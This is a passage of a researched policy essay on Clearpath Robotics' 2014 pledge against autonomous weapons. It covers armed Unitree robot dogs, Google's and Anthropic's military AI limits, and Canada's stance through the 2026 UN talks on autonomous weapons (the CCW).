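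Probably none of these is a killer robot in Clearpath's sense. A Unitree employee named Huang told Sky News (*China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most*, 2024) that the dog "doesn't have a brain" and needed a person to steer it. Huang had an interest in making it sound harmless, but the footage does show roughly that, an ordinary rifle bolted onto a remote-controlled robot. The 2014 and 2018 pledges would not cover such a weapon, though it is exactly what the six companies objected to in 2022.

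Nobody has shown that Unitree broke its promise by fitting a weapon itself. The company says that it does not sell to the Chinese military, and in August 2025 it stated that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. Huang said the company could not control what buyers did with the robot dog, but was thinking about how to prohibit military use. Gariepy had explained the pictures of armed Clearpath robots in much the same way, and those robots had also passed through a university.

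Unitree looks worst on its promise to check customers. In Chinese procurement records from 2018 to May 2025, Kharon found at least eight universities that bought Unitree robots and held licences for classified defence work. One was North University of China, which is known for weapons research. Its documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, listed the purpose of the purchase as "weapon science and technology". A company that had seriously promised to review its customers' plans should have questioned that university, even if a reseller handled the order and Unitree never saw those words. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), an American congressional committee that wants the government to act against Unitree, pointed to the same university and to Beihang University, which does missile research.

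Unitree could not easily clear this up. China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what anyone may publish about the military, and a researcher at the RAND Corporation told Kharon that Unitree might break the law by disclosing what it knew. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions.

More recently, *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) again described an armed Unitree robot on state television with Chinese troops. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an armed version of Unitree's new AS2-W had appeared in military drills in or near Mongolia some weeks before the ordinary version came out. If that order is right, someone armed the robot before the public could buy one. It would be hard to attribute this to a customer who modified a robot after an ordinary sale, although Unitree may have supplied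 early units to a buyer who then passed them on.

Martina also found that the US Army had paid for much of the research behind these robots. Three leading researchers on the project and a former defence official said that Unitree had based its most successful dogs on the project's advances in four-legged walking. So even if all six companies had kept their promise, others could already learn how to build such a robot.

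Other companies never made the promise. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, showed one with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in 2021 and did not sign the 2022 letter. Its chief executive has said that the company won't dictate to government customers how they use its products.

### Google and Anthropic

Makers of AI software have set limits of their own, and here the connection with Clearpath gets much thinner.

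Google's limit on weapons work came out of a dispute with its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company published a set of AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

The staff protests are enough to explain Google's principles, which it published a month before the 2018 pledge came out. Hassabis and Suleyman, whose company Google owned, did sign the 2017 letter with Gariepy, and Google DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge alongside Clearpath.

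The 2025 change did not release Google DeepMind from the 2018 pledge, and DeepMind is still listed as a signer. Google's old principle covered weapons in general, while the pledge covers only those that kill without a human decision. Helping with a weapon that a person fires would therefore not break the pledge. Google itself never signed, so it is unclear whether the pledge limits the rest of the company.

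Anthropic's limit came under far more pressure. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. According to Reevely (2026), in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with it. The government also moved to bar the company from its own contracts, and President Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". The two sides were still feuding in public in April, when Scott interviewed Gariepy.

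Clearpath never named a customer it had lost because of its pledge, but Anthropic's refusal did the company visible harm within days. The difference probably has more to do with what the customer wanted than with the two promises. No army is known to have asked Clearpath for a lethal autonomous weapon and taken offence when it refused, whereas the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models in ways that the company had ruled out.

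The two companies also gave different reasons. Anthropic argued that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", an objection that would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough. In 2014, Gariepy had also objected to the effect of such weapons on their owners, which more reliable software would not change.

Gariepy sided with Anthropic when Scott asked him about the dispute, though he said it was hard to tell what the parties had agreed. He suspected that Anthropic's staff knew things about their models that outsiders did not, because nobody "in their right mind" would pick a fight with the Department of Defense without a reason. He also thought it made no sense for the government to call a company a risk and then talk of more or less nationalising it.

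He seems to go further than Anthropic did in saying that using a large language model for targeting decisions was "not the best way forward". Reevely wrote in March that the US military was reportedly using Claude, Anthropic's model, to choose and rank targets in Iran. If people approved those strikes, the system was not a fully autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's refusal did not cover it.

Scott connected the two companies by asking about Clearpath's 2014 pledge and then about Anthropic in the same interview. Reevely wrote at length about Anthropic, Canada and killer robots without mentioning Clearpath. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had the pledge in mind, and the company had its own reasons for its limits.

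Cohere, Canada's best-known AI company, has been looking for defence work. Twelve years after Clearpath's letter, Reevely asked Cohere whether it would insist on contract terms to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons. A spokesperson did not answer directly and said that the company worked with allied governments under established legal and oversight systems.

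## Canadian policy on autonomous weapons since the pledge

When Clearpath called for an international ban in August 2014, neither Canada's foreign ministry nor its defence department had a declared position on autonomous weapons. The government took more than five years to adopt a ban as its goal, and critics say it has done little since then to achieve one.

On the day the pledge came out, Mines Action Canada asked other robotics companies for similar statements and asked the public to sign a petition called Keep Killer Robots Fiction. Hannon argued that Clearpath had shown that research on autonomous robots, even military ones, did not require building killer robots. This was a useful answer to people who feared a ban would hold back robotics. The group made no demand of the Canadian government in that announcement.

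### A ban the government first called premature

For the next few years Canada was "more an observer than a participant" in the Geneva talks, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*. Like the Netherlands, Canada argued that existing international law was enough. Its diplomats kept repeating the national defence policy's only sentence on the subject, which committed the armed forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Project Ploughshares' *More clarity on Canada’s views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* pointed out that the policy did not explain how to decide what was appropriate.

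In November 2017, 200 Canadian AI experts and researchers appealed to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to act on autonomous weapons. Six months later the government said that a ban would be "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist", according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), a briefing for members of Parliament. Campaigners wanted a ban precisely because the weapons did not exist yet.

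Trudeau changed course on 13 December 2019, when he published his mandate letters, which tell each minister what to work on. The *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* (Prime Minister's Office, 2019) instructed François-Philippe Champagne to promote an international ban on developing and using "fully autonomous weapons systems". Mines Action Canada called this "pretty big news" after years of "waffling".

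Shapiro finished the briefing a week later and noted that Canada had still issued no formal statement supporting a ban. Canada was also missing from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list of 29 governments that wanted a ban, but the list dated from October and so is weak evidence. The instruction did set Canada apart from the United States, Britain and France, which all opposed a ban.

### What happened to the instruction

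Champagne's officials addressed the task in a memorandum to him dated 12 February 2020, according to the public record of Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020). They marked it "for information", so they were not asking him for a decision.

That September, Canada stayed silent through a week of online sessions on the subject, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. The pandemic partly explains this inactivity, but Germany still took a leading role that year.

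The task passed to the next foreign minister, Marc Garneau, in January 2021. Trudeau wrote in the Prime Minister's Office's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) that it did not replace earlier commitments. Under Garneau's successor, Mélanie Joly, the government seems to have dropped the instruction. Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) concluded that dropping it made no difference, because the mandate "was never implemented". Project Ploughshares campaigns for a treaty and may judge implementation strictly, but Canada's silence in Geneva supports its view.

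In March 2022 Canada joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices that appeared to be voluntary. A group of 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, wanted a stronger approach, with limits and other regulations on certain types of weapon.

Project Ploughshares offered two explanations for Canada's position. The first was that Canada follows its allies, above all the United States, with which it runs the continental air defence command NORAD. The second was that the foreign ministry and the defence department seemed to disagree, with the military keener to keep its options open. Neither explanation comes from the government, but the first is consistent with which countries Canada sided with in 2022.

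Canada has since put more work into non-binding rules. It signed the declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and it leads the declaration's working group on accountability, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*. In 2024 it was one of 61 countries that endorsed a document on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul. Bill Blair, then defence minister, said there that Canada would use AI to improve the work of its soldiers, not replace them, CKOM reported.

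### The government's reasons

*Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems* is the fullest official explanation of Canadian policy on autonomous weapons. The government sent it to the UN after a General Assembly resolution of December 2023 asked states for their views.

Canada argued that the laws of war already require human involvement and that people must remain responsible for what a weapon does. On this view, a weapon that could operate without any human control would already break the law. Canada also reviews the legality of every new weapon before using it. It accepted that a binding treaty was one option, but said it was "unclear at this stage" what gap in the law a treaty would fill.

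The reply was firmer on the weapons themselves. Canada opposed fully autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could easily trace who had made a decision. It also worried that biases in the software could put women and children at greater risk.

But Canada weakened its own grounds for doubting a treaty when it wrote in the same reply that states still had to agree on what human involvement meant and where to draw the line between legal and illegal weapons. That is a fairly large gap, and a treaty could fill it. Project Ploughshares had already given an example of the problem. If an algorithm picks the target and an operator merely approves it, existing law does not settle who made the decision.

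The defence department has a stricter rule for its own forces. One principle in its 2024 AI strategy (Department of National Defence, 2024) is that uses of AI involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". The same passage in the Government of Canada's *Guiding Principles* allows minimal human involvement where the risk is low. A department spokesperson, Kened Sadiku, told Reevely that a person can challenge biased data and that somebody can then be held to account.

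This rule is the closest Canadian policy has come to Clearpath's pledge, but it is a principle in one department's strategy, not a law. It does not bind Canadian companies that sell to other armies, and a later government could change it without a vote in Parliament.

No official document is known to credit Clearpath with any of these steps. The reply to the UN thanks civil society and international organisations but names no company. Shapiro cited Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada on the danger of biased targeting but did not mention Clearpath in the text of the briefing. These omissions are only weak evidence that the pledge had no influence, since governments seldom list the people who persuaded them.

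### The Geneva talks in 2026

By 2026 it was harder to say that Canada was silent on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted the statements at the March session of the CCW's expert group and listed Canada among the 26 most active countries, with between five and nine statements.

In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Craig Martin accused the Canadian government of "studied ambiguity" for expressing support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons while avoiding any concrete support for negotiating new binding obligations. He also thought the government had enacted no meaningful limits at home, so he apparently gives the defence department's rule little weight.

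Martin wanted Canada to back the "rolling text", a set of draft treaty elements that the Dutch chair of the expert group had revised from session to session since 2024. He argued that Canada would give up little by doing so, because the draft matched its stated positions on human control and the laws of war. Canada had also submitted its own working papers on biased algorithms and on how to base rules on existing law. He called the earlier ambiguity "understandable", but thought there was no time left for it because the group's mandate was due to expire in November.

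In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research counted 46 supporters by the end of that year, and another 26 joined in March 2026, bringing the total to 72. By 4 September the total was 76, including a majority of the convention's members (70). Martin was still urging Canada to support the text after the March session, so Canada presumably had not yet done so.

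In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly appealed for binding rules. They argued that governments could not "remain passive" when the people who built the technology were asking for limits. Clearpath had helped to make that argument possible, but many engineers had raised the alarm by then, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) does not name any company.

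The convention's members held their review conference from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, but not Canada, proposed starting negotiations on a treaty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. At first, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the proposal's operative parts as disputed. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

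The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the instrument could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Løvold, who works with a group that campaigns for a treaty, was much more critical, writing that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted.

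Canada's part in the outcome is unclear. Løvold and ABC News focused on Russia and the United States and did not mention Canada, and delegates did much of the late bargaining in private. Canadian support would probably not have saved the proposal, because a single objection was enough to block it. But the result lets Canada postpone its choice for up to two more years.

Paul Hannon, probably the same man who had welcomed Clearpath's pledge for Mines Action Canada, commented under Løvold's article that the convention had achieved "nothing of substance since 1995", the year of the ban on blinding lasers. He wanted a treaty negotiated outside the convention, as the land mine ban that Canada hosted in 1997 had been. If like-minded states try this again, Canada could no longer cite the lack of consensus as a reason to wait.

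### More money for military robots

While the talks dragged on, Canada began to spend much more on defence. *Robotics firms want in on Canada's defence spending spree* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes the rush for contracts that year, when the government planned to spend an extra C$9 billion, including almost C$2.7 billion on industrial capacity and digital technology. Canada has also accepted NATO's target of spending five per cent of economic output on defence and security by 2035.

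Robot makers want some of this money. At a Canadian Robotics Council symposium in Kingston in October 2025, the retired general Frances Allen said commanders were interested in exoskeletons that make soldiers stronger and machines that watch remote areas. Cellula Robotics, which makes underwater drones for science and the energy industry, reported a lot of interest from navies. Its president, Eric Jackson, who has a commercial interest in the drones, claimed that a swarm of them costing C$5 million to C$20 million each could track enemy ships as effectively as a C$10 billion submarine. The same dual-use drones could also lay or clear mines.

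Gariepy, who chairs the council, told Scott in April 2026 that he was glad the new Defence Industrial Strategy had identified robotics as a "sovereign capability", roughly one that a country wants to be able to supply itself. He argued that Canada needs machines that let a small force do more because it has a small population and a lot of hostile Arctic territory. He pointed to Ukraine, which had rebuilt much of its economy around drones, and complained that Canada was not moving fast enough.

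This work is consistent with the 2014 pledge, which allowed military robots. But the best-known Canadian robot maker to have asked the government for a ban on autonomous weapons now urges it to buy and build more robots. The second request fits current spending much better. Most of the machines for sale are for surveillance or transport. Brent Barron, of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, told Hemmadi that autonomous weapons "creep people out" and that most Canadian dual-use work was not about "putting a gun on a robot".

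In December 2025 the defence department helped pay for a workshop on autonomous systems, where participants discussed slow procurement, the ethics of lethal force and the risk of a "capability gap", according to the CDA Institute (2026). Shapiro had raised a similar worry in 2019, that even if Canada renounces these weapons, its soldiers may face an enemy that has them and makes decisions faster than any person can.

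Parliament has given autonomous weapons little attention. A House of Commons committee studied AI in Canadian industry in 2026, and these weapons came up only once, in testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He recommended regulation, international cooperation and training models to respect legal limits. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer with Mines Action Canada, found the lack of discussion worrying, though an industry committee was not the most likely place for it. Giuliani called for a binding treaty and domestic rules such as import controls and independent audits of military AI.

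### Whether Canada can hold its position

Canadian experts disagree about whether humans will stay in the loop. Daniel Araya, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, told Reevely that they would not. He said that AI is "too fast, too efficient and too strategic" for people to keep mediating its decisions in war, and that neither China nor the United States is likely to stop. He therefore considers lethal autonomous weapons inevitable.

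Araya thinks autonomous weapons might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and wants Canada to mediate talks on international limits. His prediction is mostly about two great powers, so it does not follow that Canada has to build such weapons. However, because Canada shares its air defence with the United States, it may find it hard to keep its own rules separate.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, is more hopeful about cooperation between states but doubts that a human in the loop is enough. She said AI had increased the Israeli military's targets from about 100 a year to 100 a day. At that pace, the people who approve strikes may not have time to assess them. Canada could follow its own rule fully and still have this problem, because the rule requires a person but sets no minimum time for assessing a strike.

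Leah West, a former military officer who teaches at Carleton University, is less concerned about keeping a human in the loop. She questioned whether it makes any difference where only combatants are in range. She worries about towns and other places full of civilians, which current systems cannot handle. She thinks the existing laws of war are adequate because whoever lets a machine act autonomously remains responsible for what it does. Her view is close to the government's argument at the UN and to Gariepy's emphasis on accountability in 2026.

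But that argument depends on armies obeying the law, and West admitted that an American strike on the survivors of a boat attack off Venezuela had shaken her faith that they would. She expects public pressure to produce an international agreement eventually, though probably only after "something catastrophic".
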